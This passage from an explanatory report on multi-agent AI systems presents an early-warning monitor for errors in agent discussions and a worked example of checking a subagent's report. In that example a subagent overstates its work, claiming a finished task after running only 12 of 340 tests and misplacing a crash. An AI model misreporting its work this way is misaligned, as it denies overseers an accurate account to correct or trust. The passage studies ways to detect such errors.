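Pitre and colleagues also built a monitor designed to warn of an error one round before it begins. It uses only patterns in the agents' answers, such as disagreement, changes of mind and stated confidence. Because it doesn't read the agents' messages, it takes little compute to run. They tested it on the 304 paired discussions described earlier.

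| Error | Warnings that were right | Errors caught | Overall accuracy | Accuracy if it never warned |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Premature consensus | 60% | 69% | 66% | 56% |
| Failure to settle a disagreement correctly | 52% | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| Failure to recover after an "unknown" answer | 88% | 74% | 89% | 69% |

For premature consensus, the monitor would have caught about 92 of 134 cases and raised about 62 false alarms. The warning for "unknown" answers was much more accurate. Pitre and colleagues suggest responses such as checking evidence or asking the agents again, but didn't test whether acting on the warnings improved the final answers.

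### Three errors in one report

Suppose all three claims in the shop's report are false. The crash starts in the invoicing code, not the parser, the subagent ran only 12 of the 340 tests, and the two agents have different interfaces in mind. The table shows which of these errors each remedy could catch, based on how the remedy works rather than on a side-by-side trial.

| Remedy | Wrong fact | Unfinished task | Mismatched meaning |
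| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Calibration training | May lower the 90% | Only if training checked reports against logs | Only if training compared both agents' answers |
| Reward for admitting failure | No | Makes an admission more likely | No |
| Evidence attached to the claim | Shows whether the subagent reproduced the crash | Yes, the log shows 12 tests | No |
| Conformal filter | Holds back the claim if confidence is low | No | No |
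| Restatement in the subagent's own words | No | No | If the orchestrator notices that the blank is missing |
| Diagnostic question | No | No | Yes, if it asks about missing dates |
| Comparing facts across agents | If another agent has contrary evidence | No | No |
| Inspecting the result | Yes, by reproducing the crash | Yes, by running all the tests | Only if the inspection covers missing dates |
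| Track record | Suggests a recheck | Suggests a recheck | Suggests a recheck |
| Early-warning monitor | Only in a group discussion, and weakly | No | No |

The orchestrator could check for all three errors with little effort. Before the work starts, it would ask the subagent what the parser should pass on when the date is missing, because a mismatch found later means rewriting finished code. After the work, software would try to reproduce the original crash and run all 340 tests.

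The existing tests don't cover missing dates, so the orchestrator should also turn the agreed answer into a test that an order with no delivery date produces a blank. This test would catch the mistake even if the subagent answered correctly at the start and then wrote code that produced an error message.
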